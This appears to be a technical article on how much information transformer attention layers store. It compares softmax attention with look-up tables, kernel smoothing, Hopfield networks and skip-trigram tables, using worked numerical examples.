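# How much information attention layers hold, compared with a look-up table

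## What an attention layer computes, and the two tables it can be compared with

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. It alternates between attention layers, which move information from one place in the text to another, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process each place separately. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. It described attention in database terms, as an operation that compares a query with a set of keys, each of which has a value.

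That vocabulary suggests that attention is a blurrier kind of look-up table. The idea is testable because a table's size can be calculated. If attention is a look-up, a layer with a given number of weights should hold a table of some definite size, and we can check whether it does better or worse than a plain table. But "table" means two different things in this literature, and we need the formula to see why.

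### One head, step by step

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The vocabulary is the set of all tokens, about 37,000 in the English-German experiment of 2017. An embedding matrix gives each token a vector, which has 512 numbers in the base model of Vaswani and colleagues. The attention formula does not account for word order, so the model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position.

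From then on, every position has a running vector. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's best guess.

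An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head has matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V, which turn the running vector x_i at position i into a short query vector q_i, key vector k_i and value vector v_i. The length of these vectors is called the head dimension, d_k, and is 64 in the 2017 model. Values can have a different length from queries and keys, but usually don't.

To produce its output at position i, the head takes the dot product of q_i with the key at every position it may read, and divides by √d_k. In a language model a mask blocks all later positions, because otherwise the model could simply read the token it has to predict. The results are the attention scores. A function called softmax then exponentiates each score and divides by the total, which yields positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the average of the values under those weights. With a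 row for each position, the whole computation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Suppose three positions get scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the head returns a mixture in which the best match makes up two thirds. With scores of 20, 10 and 0, the best match would make up more than 99.99%, and the head would return almost exactly the best match's value.

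A fourth matrix, W_O, maps the result back to full length, and the head adds it to the running vector. Vaswani and colleagues instead describe joining the outputs of all eight heads end to end and multiplying by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that the two methods give the same result, so one can treat the heads as independent and sum their contributions to the vector.

An MLP layer has no queries or keys. It applies the same weights at every position and uses no information from other positions. In the 2017 model, it multiplies the 512 numbers at a position by one matrix to get 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero, and multiplies the result by another matrix to get back to 512. MLP layers hold about two thirds of the parameters of a standard transformer, according to Elhage and colleagues. Much of the work on attention capacity nonetheless studies attention-only models,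 because without MLP layers, whatever the model has memorized must be in the attention weights or the embeddings.

### Where to read and what to write

The four matrices of a head really do two jobs. Writing out the score between positions i and j gives

q_i · k_j = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j

so W_Q and W_K only ever matter through their product. The same goes for W_V and W_O, since nothing non-linear happens between them. That leaves a head with query-key weights, W_QᵀW_K, which decide which positions it reads from, and value-output weights, W_O W_V, which decide what it writes once it has read a position. (Papers call these the QK circuit and the OV or VO circuit.) In these terms,

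output at i = Σ_j a_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

where a_ij is the softmax weight that position i puts on position j. Elhage and colleagues suggest a thought experiment to show how cleanly the jobs separate. Run a one-layer model once and record all the a_ij. Then run it again with those weights frozen. In the second run the logits are a linear function of the tokens, so all the non-linearity of an attention layer lies in the choice of where to read.

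Both products are 512 × 512 matrices in the 2017 model, but each passes through a bottleneck of 64 numbers, so its rank, the number of independent patterns in it, can't exceed 64. Each matrix has 262,144 cells, and the head has only 65,536 adjustable numbers to fill them with. Many of the capacity results depend on this bottleneck.

For a model with a single attention layer and no MLP, one can go further and multiply the embedding and unembedding into the weights as well. Each head then has two matrices, M_QK and M_VO, with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Wong (2025), in *Paying Attention to Facts*, uses this form, which (leaving out position vectors and a rescaling step called layer normalization) comes to

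logits = X M_EU + Σ_h softmax(X M_QK Xᵀ) X M_VO

Here X records which token is at each position, the sum runs over the heads, and softmax includes the mask and the scaling. The term X M_EU is a direct path from embedding to unembedding, through which the current token influences the prediction without attention. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each expanded matrix has 2.5 billion cells, but its rank is at most the head dimension.

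### Two tables under one word

The usual explanation of attention starts from a dictionary in a programming language. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland*, a 2024 deep-learning textbook, uses a Python dictionary with an entry under "Simone". The query "Simone" returns the stored value, but the misspelt "Smone" returns an error. A looser rule would return the value whose key is closest to the query. If the keys and queries are vectors, this differs from attention only in returning a single value instead of a weighted average of the values.

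Attention averages over the entries so that gradient descent can train it. Picking only the highest-scoring entry has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent would get no signal about which way to move the model's parameters. *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (2023) derives attention as a relaxed version of the hard look-up and notes that, as a side effect, every attention weight is above zero, so every entry contributes a little to the average.

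The table described so far is the context table, whose entries are keys and values computed from the current prompt. A new prompt brings new entries. *Longer Attention Span* (2025) is referring to this table when it calls attention a "soft lookup". *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* (2025) gives a clear example. The prompt alternates keys and values, then repeats one of the keys, and the model has to return that key's value. The next prompt may pair the same keys with different values, and the same weights must still return the right one, so the weights hold a procedure for reading the table and none of its entries.

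The other kind of table is stored in the weights and is the same for every prompt. Elhage and colleagues mean this kind when they describe one-layer models as "look-up tables of skip-trigrams" (patterns in which an earlier token and the current one raise the probability of a third). So does Arora, whose blog post *Some intuitions about transformers* speculates that an MLP layer may be "a sort of lookup" for knowledge. Wong's toy database is another example. It maps a subject and a predicate to an object, so that "Astrid born_in" must yield "Singapore". The prompt doesn't mention Singapore, so the answer has to come from the weights.

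A head uses both tables at once, which is probably why they're easy to confuse. Given "Astrid born_in", the context table has two rows, one per token. The head may read the row for "Astrid", and the value there can push the prediction towards "Singapore", but only because training has stored that fact, which belongs to the fixed table, in the value-output weights.

### The size of a table in bits

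For a fixed table the size is

number of entries × log₂(number of possible answers)

since singling out one of n equally likely answers takes log₂ n bits. Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre (2024), in *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers*, ran experiments on a case small enough to work through. They took a vocabulary of 50 tokens and assigned one correct next token to every ordered pair. That makes 50 × 50 = 2,500 entries. Each answer is one of 50 tokens, and log₂ 50 is about 5.64, so the table takes about 14,100 bits, or 1.8 kilobytes. Tables of this kind grow fast. With sequences of three tokens there would be 125,000 entries and about 705,000 bits, and a table of all pairs from a vocabulary of 50,000 would need roughly 4.9 gigabytes.

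The formula assumes that the answers follow no pattern. Wong gives a database of five subject-predicate pairs that all have the same object. With 50 possible objects, the formula gives 28 bits, but a model can pass the test by giving the same answer every time. Lucky guesses also have to be subtracted. On the 50-token table, a model that has stored nothing still gets about 50 of the 2,500 entries right by chance, and Dana and colleagues correct for this when they convert accuracy into associations.

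A context table can be sized the same way. Twenty key-value pairs over the same 50 tokens carry about 113 bits in their values, but the prompt supplies those bits, so the weights don't need to store them.

Counting the bits a layer holds requires deciding how precise its numbers are. With unlimited precision the comparison is meaningless, because the digits of a single weight could encode all 14,100 bits. Arbitrary real numbers are widely regarded as unrealistic for this sort of reason, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). Too little precision is also a problem, because at a fixed precision a head can't keep spreading its attention evenly as prompts get longer. Theorists commonly use a precision that grows with the logarithm of the prompt length.

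One head of the 2017 model has 4 × 512 × 64 weights. At an ordinary 16 bits per number, they occupy about 2.1 million bits, about 150 times the size of the 50-token table. A head therefore has more than enough storage, at least for small tables, but it's unclear how much of that storage the formula lets it use.

### Three quantities called capacity

Papers on this question don't all measure the same thing. Dana and colleagues define an association as an input sequence together with the next token it must yield, and capacity as the largest number of associations a model can get exactly right. This is the natural measure for a fixed table because each association is one entry. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) counts in much the same way for models that also have MLP layers, but treats a set of facts as stored once accuracy reaches 99%.

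Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, counts relations. A relation is an ordered pair of tokens in which the first must attend to the second whenever both are in the context. The answer token plays no part in this, so the theory can leave out the value-output weights and cover only how large the query-key weights have to be. With the same 50 tokens, there are again 2,500 ordered pairs, but each needs only a yes or a no, so an arbitrary set of relations takes 2,500 bits instead of 14,100.

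Another measure is the amount of information a layer can pass from one part of the prompt to another in one step. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, study this using communication complexity, the theory of how many bits two people must exchange to compute something when each holds part of the input. *Every Bit Counts* (2026) covers the simplest case, a single head whose values are single numbers with p bits of precision. The head's output is a ratio of two sums, so a person holding half the prompt can summarize that half in two numbers, or 2p bits.

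Applying a result about one of these measures to another requires an argument, and often nobody has one. Adler says that bounds on associations and bounds on relations don't directly imply each other. A set of relations must be computed correctly in every possible context, and 50 tokens form about 10¹⁵ subsets. Memorizing each subset as a separate association would be impractical, and Adler knows of no efficient conversion in either direction.

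The amount of information stored and the amount passed between positions can differ even more. To use the 50-token table, the final position needs only the identity of the token before it, which is at most 5.64 bits, even though the table itself occupies thousands. Checking whether a prompt's two halves, each a string of m bits, are equal requires no memorized facts, but the proof in *Every Bit Counts* shows that at least m bits must pass from one half to the other. A single head of the kind just described therefore fails unless its precision is at least m/2 bits.

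## Reading one item from the context: when softmax acts as a look-up

Softmax gives every entry some weight, so a head can only approximate an exact look-up in its context table. The approximation is closer when the matching entry's score is further above the others and when there are fewer other entries.

### Attention as kernel smoothing

In its strongest form, the smoothed look-up reading is an identity between two formulas. In 1964 E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson independently proposed a way to estimate an unknown function from examples. Given inputs k_1, ..., k_n with known outputs v_1, ..., v_n, their estimate at a new input q is

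Σ_i K(k_i, q) v_i / Σ_j K(k_j, q)

where the kernel K measures how similar two inputs are. With K(k, q) = exp(k · q / √d_k), this is the attention formula. Shalizi (2023), in the notebook page *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, concludes that attention reinvented kernel smoothing, and credits Tsai and colleagues (2019) with publishing the point first.

The textbook chapter *Queries, Keys, and Values* gives a small example in which the keys 2 and 5 have the values 10 and 20, and the query is 4. If each score is minus the squared distance to the query, the scores are −4 and −1, the weights are about 0.05 and 0.95, and the result is about 19.5. Dividing both scores by 10 would give about 15.7. *Cubit* (2026) points out that multiplying the scores by ever larger numbers turns this weighted average into a nearest-neighbour look-up.

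These scores come from distances, whereas attention uses dot products. Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression*, show when the two agree. If the query and all the keys have length 1, then ‖k − q‖² = 2 − 2 k · q, and a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth h becomes

exp(−‖k − q‖² / 2h²) = exp(−1/h²) · exp(k · q / h²)

The first factor is the same for every key, so it cancels when the weights are normalized. The remaining factor gives softmax attention with temperature h² (the number that divides the dot products). A transformer divides by √d_k, so its bandwidth h is the fourth root of d_k, or about 2.8 for a head dimension of 64.

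That is very wide, since two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart. All scores would lie between −1/8 and 1/8, so no key could get more than 1.28 times the weight of another. A head that picks out one item therefore needs longer vectors.

The derivation also works for lengths other than 1. The query's length cancels, so the keys only need to have the same length as each other. If their lengths differ, attention equals the Gaussian kernel times an extra factor exp(‖k‖² / 2h²), which favours long keys. For a query of length 1, a key three times as long in the same direction gets more weight than a key identical to the query, so the head doesn't read the nearest item.

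### How large the score gap has to be

Suppose there are n items, the matching key scores s, and every other key scores s − g, where g is the score gap. The matching item's weight is

e^s / (e^s + (n − 1) e^(s−g)) = 1 / (1 + (n − 1) e^(−g))

If the other scores vary, g can stand for the gap between the top score and the runner-up, and the formula then gives the minimum weight on the top item. Solving for g, a weight of w needs a gap of ln(n − 1) + ln(w / (1 − w)). For a weight of 99%, the second term is about 4.6, so the head needs a gap of about 11.5 with 1,000 items and about 18.4 with a million.

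| Score gap | Weight on the match, 1,000 items | Weight on the match, 1,000,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 12.9% | 0.015% |
| 8 | 74.9% | 0.3% |
| 11.5 | 99.0% | 9.0% |
| 18.4 | 99.999% | 99.0% |

A gap of 8 is a natural case for a head dimension of 64. If the query and the matching key are the same vector, with 64 coordinates of size 1, their dot product is 64 and their score is 64/√64 = 8. If all other keys score 0, the head does a passable look-up among 1,000 items, but among a million it returns nearly the average of the other values.

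The head returns w times the right value plus (1 − w) times the average of the rest. At a gap of zero, this is the plain average of all the values. Whether a mixture counts as a failure depends on how later steps use it. Suppose each possible value has its own direction and a later step picks the strongest one. The matching item has e^g times the weight of any other single item, so the right value can be picked even with a small share of the total weight. A wrong value is picked only if it occurs more than e^g times. If 300 of the 1,000 items hold the same wrong value, the gap has to exceed ln 300, or about 5.7. Requiring 99% of the weight to be on the matching item is therefore a strict standard for a table of mostly distinct values, and less strict for ordinary text, where commas and articles recur often.

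### Looking up a position by its number

Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, collect weights that people have written by hand to make transformers run particular algorithms. One recipe, from Barcelo and colleagues (2024), performs an index look-up, in which a position holds a number q and must fetch the value stored at position q. Every position j carries j and j² in its vector. The query is (q, 1) and the key is (2j, −j²), so the score is

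2qj − j² = q² − (q − j)²

which is highest at j = q. For q = 3, positions 1 to 5 score 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5. With hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest score, the look-up is exact at any length, and queries and keys need only two numbers each. The −j² also corrects for the unequal lengths of the keys, so with softmax this head is a true Gaussian smoother over positions.

Softmax gives the right position only 56% of the weight here, because its neighbours score just 1 less. The share is still 56% in the middle of a million positions, since positions two, three and four steps away score 4, 9 and 16 less and so add little weight. Multiplying the queries by 5.3 raises the share to 99% at any length. The general formula would require a gap of 18.4 to reach 99% with a million items, because it assumes that every wrong key scores as high as the gap allows.

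This look-up needs high numerical precision. Near position one million, the scores are around 10¹², and resolving a difference of 1 at that size takes about 40 bits, while an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number has only 24 for its digits.

Other recipes use more coordinates and smaller numbers. The simplest gives each position its own coordinate, so a million positions need a million coordinates. Another uses random vectors that are almost at right angles, and the number of coordinates it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of positions. With the constants that Yang and colleagues give, a gap of 1/2 takes about 2,800 coordinates for a million positions. For 1,000 positions it takes about 1,460, more than the 1,000 that the simplest recipe needs.

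Softmax leaves an error in all these recipes, and Yang and colleagues describe two ways to remove it. If the values are only 0 or 1, scaling the queries until the gap reaches ln(8N), where N is the maximum length, keeps the error below 1/4, and an MLP can then round the result. That takes a gap of about 9.0 for 1,000 positions and 15.9 for a million. At limited precision, one can instead scale the queries until the other attention weights round to zero. Softmax transformers can therefore do exact look-ups by rounding, but the recipes don't establish whether training would find such parameters.

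### The exponential capacity of Hopfield networks

Almost-perpendicular vectors are useful because a space of d dimensions has room for exponentially many of them. A well-known claim about the capacity of attention has a similar basis. A Hopfield network is an associative memory that stores a set of vectors, called patterns, and completes a damaged pattern by moving towards the stored one it resembles. The classical design of 1982 holds about 0.138d patterns if one tolerates small errors. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, define a continuous version that updates its state ξ by

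ξ_new = X softmax(β Xᵀ ξ)

The columns of X are the stored patterns. If the patterns are keys, the state is a query, and β = 1/√d_k, then this update is the read step of attention. Multiplying by a value matrix then turns the retrieved key into a value.

X holds every pattern in full and gains a column with each new one. In a language model the patterns are the keys of the current prompt, so X is a context table. "Exponential storage capacity" therefore refers to how many keys can share a space before softmax starts to mix them up, not to facts stored in the weights.

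Ramsauer and colleagues count a pattern as stored if it has a sphere around it, separate from all the other spheres, within which every starting point converges to the same fixed point. For random patterns on a sphere of radius K√(d − 1), they prove that with probability 1 − p the network can store at least

√p · c^((d−1)/4)

patterns, where c depends on β, K, d and p. They give two settings, both with β = 1 and p = 0.001. With d = 20 and K = 3, c is at least 3.15, and the guarantee works out at about 7 patterns. With d = 75 and K = 1, c exceeds 1.37 and the guarantee is about 11. The exponential takes over later, and with K = 1 and d = 513 the same formula gives about 7 × 10¹⁴.

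A transformer with a head dimension of 64, however, uses β = 1/8 rather than 1. With K = 1 (coordinates of size about 1), the formula then gives less than one pattern, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Making the vectors three times as long brings the guarantee back to about 7 patterns. This is only a lower bound, and real heads may do much better. Still, the exponential claim depends on patterns that are random and long enough to lie far apart, and the keys of a real prompt need not be random or that long.

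The proof measures distance by the separation Δ_i = x_i · x_i − max_j x_i · x_j, where j runs over the other patterns. Multiplying this by β gives the score gap when a pattern is its own query. For starting points close enough to the pattern, the retrieval error shrinks in proportion to (N − 1) e^(−βΔ), the same expression as in the look-up calculation.

The network's output depends on how the patterns are arranged. A well-separated pattern has a fixed point of its own, and the network returns a close approximation of that pattern. A cluster of similar patterns far from the rest has a metastable state, and the network returns roughly the cluster's average. If no pattern stands apart, the network returns roughly the average of all of them. Only the first case is a look-up of one item. Ramsauer and colleagues report that heads in the first layers of trained transformers mostly average over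 everything, while heads in higher layers mostly average over subsets.

Softmax gives every stored pattern some weight, so even a well-separated pattern is retrieved with a small error. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) replaces softmax with functions that can give a weight of exactly zero, which makes exact retrieval possible while keeping the exponential storage capacity.

### Kernels that reach zero

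Santos and colleagues derive such functions from the smoothing formula by replacing the Gaussian, which never reaches zero, with other kernels from statistics that do. One is the Epanechnikov kernel, which is 1 − ‖u‖² up to a distance of 1 and zero beyond. If its bandwidth adapts to the keys in the prompt, it gives sparsemax, a known alternative to softmax. Sparsemax subtracts a threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the threshold so that the weights add up to 1. Raising the kernel to a power r gives a family of functions called α-entmax, with α = 1 + 1/r, and softmax is the limit as r goes to infinity.

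Under sparsemax, a gap of 1 puts all the weight on the match, regardless of the number of other items. Under α-entmax, a gap of r is enough.

Santos and colleagues test the kernels in Memory Mosaics, a relative of the transformer that uses the same vector as query and key. In one task, the model must recall several multi-token values from a prompt. They trained on sequences of 64 tokens and tested on longer ones. At 256 tokens, accuracy was 93% with the Gaussian kernel and 100% with sparsemax. The Gaussian kernel's accuracy fell quickly on longer sequences, whereas the kernel with r = 3 still reached 89% at 1,024 tokens. Its accuracy fell to 25% at 4,096 tokens, so leaked weight can't be the only problem.

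In language modelling on simple children's stories, the sparse kernels did clearly better in shallow models, but at 12 layers nearly all the variants had about the same loss. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters. Exact zeros seem to help most when the task is a look-up in a long context.

### When the average is the right answer

A sharp look-up is desirable only if the head can identify the relevant item. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which the answer depends on a single token at a random position. Each token is a random vector. The relevant token tends to have a larger component along one hidden direction than the other tokens do, which is the only clue to its position. The answer is its component along a second hidden direction. The model has to learn both directions.

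With the right weights, softmax attention reaches the Bayes risk, the lowest average squared error that any method can achieve on this task. For squared error, the best prediction is the average of the candidate answers, each weighted by its probability of being right. Given the tokens, the probability that a position is the relevant one is proportional to the exponential of its score, so the softmax weights are exactly these probabilities. Linear attention, which replaces softmax with 1 plus the score, does not reach the Bayes risk. Comparisons with two other functions indicate that softmax needs both the exponential and the normalization to reach it.

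In the extreme case, there is no clue to which candidate answer is right. With ten tokens, averaging all the candidates then gives an error of 0.9, ignoring the prompt gives 1, and picking one candidate at random, as a hard look-up would, gives 1.8.

The setup somewhat favors this result, since Duranthon and colleagues assume that the evidence for a position is exponential in its score, and their model has no learned queries. With limited training data, softmax no longer reaches the optimum, though it still beats linear attention. They also cite Shen and colleagues (2024), who compared language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Softmax models did about as well as the alternatives on general language benchmarks and better on retrieval, as one would expect if softmax's advantage lies in look-ups.

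### What counts as near

In ordinary kernel smoothing, the statistician chooses the kernel, and "near" means near in the data. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) points out that attention instead learns its similarity measure from the answers it has to predict. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) warns against reading too much into the word "kernel", because attention's inputs are hidden states that already mix information from the whole preceding text. If training can make any two items count as near, calling attention a smoother may explain very little.

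Shalizi sharpens the objection by pointing out that we can multiply every embedding by the same invertible matrix and change the query-key weights to compensate. Every score stays the same, but the distances between embeddings can change drastically. So distance between embeddings can't determine which token attends to which, and "near" means only "gets a high score".

One way to test the objection is to use tasks where ordinary distance ought to matter. *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds* (2025) studies prompts that list points with a function's values at those points and ask for the value at a new point. With 8, 16 and 32 examples in the prompt, attention scores correlated strongly with a Gaussian kernel. The interpretation of attention as smoothing holds here in its full classical sense, but this is weak evidence about text, because nearby points in this task do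 tend to have similar values.

Memory Mosaics offers a better test because it treats two keys as near only when they really are close together. Santos and colleagues ran it on a benchmark in which the model has to infer the rules of an artificial language from sample strings. With 40,000 training examples, the Gaussian version scored 95.4% and a standard transformer 95.5%. With 1,000 examples, the Gaussian version scored 93.9% and the transformer 54.5%. Using a real distance therefore barely lowered the score on this benchmark. However, the distance is still between learned features, and since the architectures differ in other ways, the kernel may not explain the large lead with 1,000 examples.

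The objection is right about which item a head reads. The kernel formula leaves that to the query-key weights, and their rank limits how many pairings they can hold. But the objection doesn't apply to how a head combines what it reads. Whatever the kernel, a softmax head with the values 10 and 20 in its table can never return 25. Its best match also loses weight as other items join the context, unless the score gap grows. Zhao's point about mixed inputs applies only from the second layer onwards. In the first layer, a key depends only on a token and its position, so one can list how similar any two tokens are under the kernel.

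## A one-layer model read as a table of three-token patterns

If a model has only one attention layer and no MLP, we can also list what a head writes after reading each token. Elhage and colleagues concluded that such a model is an ensemble of a bigram table, which predicts the next token from the current one, and several tables of skip-trigrams, one per head. They also showed how to get these tables from the weights without running the model. However, a head holds far less than a table of three-token patterns whose entries can be set independently, yet a few heads together can do things that no such table can. Both facts make it hard to treat the layer as a fixed table and find its capacity by counting entries.

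### From the weights to the tables

Most of their models have 12 heads with a head dimension of 64, vectors of length 768 and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Each head's two tables are the expanded matrices M_QK and M_VO. With W_E for the embedding matrix and W_U for the unembedding matrix, the table of scores for all pairs of tokens is

M_QK = W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E

and the table of what the head adds to each logit after reading a token is

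M_VO = (W_U W_O W_V W_E)ᵀ

where the transpose puts the token that the head reads in the rows. Take the skip-trigram "keep ... in, then mind". A single "keep" in the prompt changes the logit of "mind" by

(attention weight from "in" to "keep") × M_VO[keep, mind]

The bigram table is the direct path, M_EU. A model with no attention layers has only this path, so the best it can do is approximate the log-probability of each possible next token given the current one. In larger models, the direct path tends to hold token pairs that no general rule of grammar covers, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

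One can read skip-trigrams from the weights by looking for triples of tokens with large entries in both of a head's tables. Elhage and colleagues found a head that predicts "nes" after "Israel ... K", as in "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. They also found patterns that compensate for quirks of tokenization. The name "Ralph" is one token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" without one, and some heads use an earlier " Ralph" to predict "alph" after "R". Most of what the heads do is some form of copying. By a measure based on the eigenvalues of the value-output matrix, 10 of the 12 heads in one model mainly raise the probability of the tokens they attend to.

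*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) also found sensible entries, in a one-layer model that includes an MLP. It looked for skip-trigrams that end in a quotation mark. For one head, 99 of the top 100 weights belonged to patterns in which a verb such as "say" or "whisper" comes before a comma or colon. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for such patterns. It derives an expression for the learned query-key weights in which the entry for two tokens reflects how well one predicts what follows the other.

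### Why a head holds less than a free table

An unconstrained table of skip-trigrams has a separate entry for every triple of tokens, so a vocabulary of N tokens needs N³ entries. For 50,000 tokens that is 1.25 × 10¹⁴. The one-layer model has about 79 million weights, nearly all of them in the embedding and unembedding, so the table has about 1.6 million entries for each weight in the model.

With the 50-token vocabulary, the free table has 125,000 entries, while a head's two tables have 2,500 cells each. The rank limit of 64 plays no part here, because a 50 × 50 matrix can't have a rank above 50 anyway. The shortfall comes from the way a head splits the work. One table relates the earlier token a to the current token b, the other relates a to the next token c, and no table relates all three. Elhage and colleagues write this as

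f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) · f₂(a, c)

Their example of the resulting errors is a head that promotes both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay". Suppose that "in" gives "keep" an attention weight of 0.6 and "at" gives it 0.4, and that reading "keep" adds 5 to the logit of "mind" and 4 to that of "bay" at full attention. (The numbers are only for illustration.) The head then makes these changes:

| Current token | Change for "mind" | Change for "bay" |
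|---|---|---|
| in | +3.0 | +2.4 |
| at | +2.0 | +1.6 |

The model should promote only "in mind" and "at bay", but it also promotes "in bay" and "at mind". Different numbers wouldn't fix this, because the product of the two right entries (here 3.0 × 1.6) always equals the product of the two wrong ones (2.4 × 2.0). Both products contain the same four factors, so setting a wrong entry to zero also sets a right one to zero.

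Other parts of the model can limit the effect of this error. If the bigram table favours "mind" over "bay" by 4 logits after "in", and "bay" over "mind" by 4 after "at", the right word still has the higher logit, by 4.6 after "in" and 3.6 after "at". But the bigram table applies whether or not "keep" came earlier, so it can't limit its correction to the contexts where the error occurs. A second head can, if one head handles "in mind" and the other "at bay", and so can an MLP. The model in *Weight-based Decomposition* has a bilinear MLP, which multiplies pairs of inputs, and one can read from its weights how the earlier token and the current one jointly affect the next.

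Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in trained heads. They think the trade-off is probably good for the model, but they did not measure how much the errors reduced prediction accuracy.

With a large vocabulary, the rank limit ties the entries further. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025), in *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*, work out what it takes to avoid this. They study linear attention with the raw scores as weights. The output for the current token b is then

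Σ_j f(b, x_j) w(x_j)

where x_j is the token at position j, f is its score and w is what the head writes for it. To represent every function of this form exactly, a layer needs vectors at least as long as the vocabulary. That would mean 50,000 numbers per token instead of 768. Ustaomeroglu and Qu expect shorter vectors to cost only a small approximation error, but they leave that question aside in the main analysis.

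Tying entries together also saves a lot of storage, because a head uses the same two tables for every pair of positions. A fully connected linear network needs separate weights for each pair. Ustaomeroglu and Qu show that, for a prompt of L tokens, it has on the order of L² times as many parameters. The models of Elhage and colleagues accept up to 2,048 tokens, and at that length L² is about 4.2 million.

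### How one token switches off another

For linear attention, the skip-trigram reading is exactly right, because each earlier token adds a contribution that doesn't depend on what else is in the prompt. Softmax changes this because the attention weights must add up to 1, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it. Elhage and colleagues mention in a footnote that the attention weights depend on all the tokens a head can read, but they don't use this fact further.

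A counter-example from 2023 uses a task with only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model must predict the fourth character from the first three. The answer is T if the string starts with AC or BD, and F otherwise.

No set of bigrams and skip-trigrams can do this. Let a, b, c and d be the amounts by which each earlier letter favours T over F when the current token is Q, and let q be the contribution of Q itself. The four strings require

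a + c + q > 0 and b + d + q > 0

a + d + q < 0 and b + c + q < 0

Adding the first two conditions gives a + b + c + d + 2q > 0, but adding the other two gives a + b + c + d + 2q < 0, which is a contradiction. The size of the table makes no difference, because any single earlier letter leaves the chance of T at 50%.

A single attention layer with two heads can solve the task. Here is one set of scores from Q, with the amount each head adds to the margin of T over F when it puts all its attention on a token:

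| Token read | Head 1 score | Head 1 effect | Head 2 score | Head 2 effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| C | 0 | +5 | 0 | −5 |
| D | 0 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Q | −10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |

For the prompt ACQ, exponentiating the scores in head 1 gives 1 for C and about 0.00005 each for A and Q, so C gets 99.99% of the attention and the head adds 5 to the margin. In head 2, A has a score of 10, which exponentiates to about 22,000, so C gets only 0.005% of the attention and its effect shrinks from −5 to −0.0002. The total is about +5, which makes the probability of T about 99.3%.

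When B replaces A, B gets nearly all the attention in head 1 and adds nothing, so C contributes only 0.0002. In head 2, B has a very low score, so C gets nearly all the attention and the margin falls by 5. The model therefore predicts F. Replacing C with D flips all the signs, so the model also gets the other two strings right.

In head 1, C has the same score and the same value-output entry in both prompts, but its effect differs by a factor of about 22,000. B's value-output entries are all zero, so a list of skip-trigrams with large effects would omit B, even though B determines whether C has much effect.

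Similarly, in ordinary text, a head might read nouns in news articles and promote related nouns. Those skip-trigrams would be unhelpful in Python code, where the same nouns may occur as variable names. The head could avoid this by giving Python keywords high attention scores and writing nothing when it reads them. If a noun has 90% of the attention and a keyword appears with a score 5 higher than the noun's, the noun's share drops to about 0.7%. Someone who looked only at the noun's entries would wrongly conclude that the head promotes related nouns everywhere.

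This mechanism is hypothetical, but small models do learn to rank tokens by attention when doing so helps with the task. In one experiment with artificial sequences, two heads learned to rank four important tokens in nearly opposite orders. When such a head attends to its second-ranked token, its highest-ranked token must be absent, and the head's output can reflect that absence.

### What a second head adds

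The counter-example uses two heads, and it has to. Write s_j for the score of position j and Z for the sum of all the exponentiated scores. Leaving out layer normalization, a model with one head gives the candidate token c the logit

M_EU[b, c] + (1/Z) Σ_j exp(s_j) M_VO[x_j, c]

Z is positive and the same for every candidate, so multiplying by it doesn't change which candidate comes first. Since Z is itself the sum of the exp(s_j), the result is

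Σ_j exp(s_j) (M_EU[b, c] + M_VO[x_j, c])

Each term involves one earlier token, the current token and the candidate next token, so the terms form an ordinary table of skip-trigrams. The most likely next token in a one-head model is therefore always the one that some such table would rank first. Competition for attention changes only how much more likely that token is than the others, much as a temperature setting would.

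With two heads there are two different sums, Z₁ and Z₂. Multiplying by both leaves terms that each involve two earlier tokens, as the four-string task requires. With H heads, the terms involve up to H earlier tokens. So if we care only about the top prediction, a one-layer model with H heads is a table of patterns up to H + 2 tokens long, with heavily tied entries. No fixed pattern length covers all one-layer models, because a model can have any number of heads.

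*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) studies a model with one attention head, trained to output the largest token in the prompt. The head attends more to larger tokens and copies the tokens it attends to, and a token's position hardly matters. Although the attention weights depend on the whole prompt, a plain table would give the same answer if each token added to its own score and larger tokens added sufficiently more.

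### Repetition, distance and context

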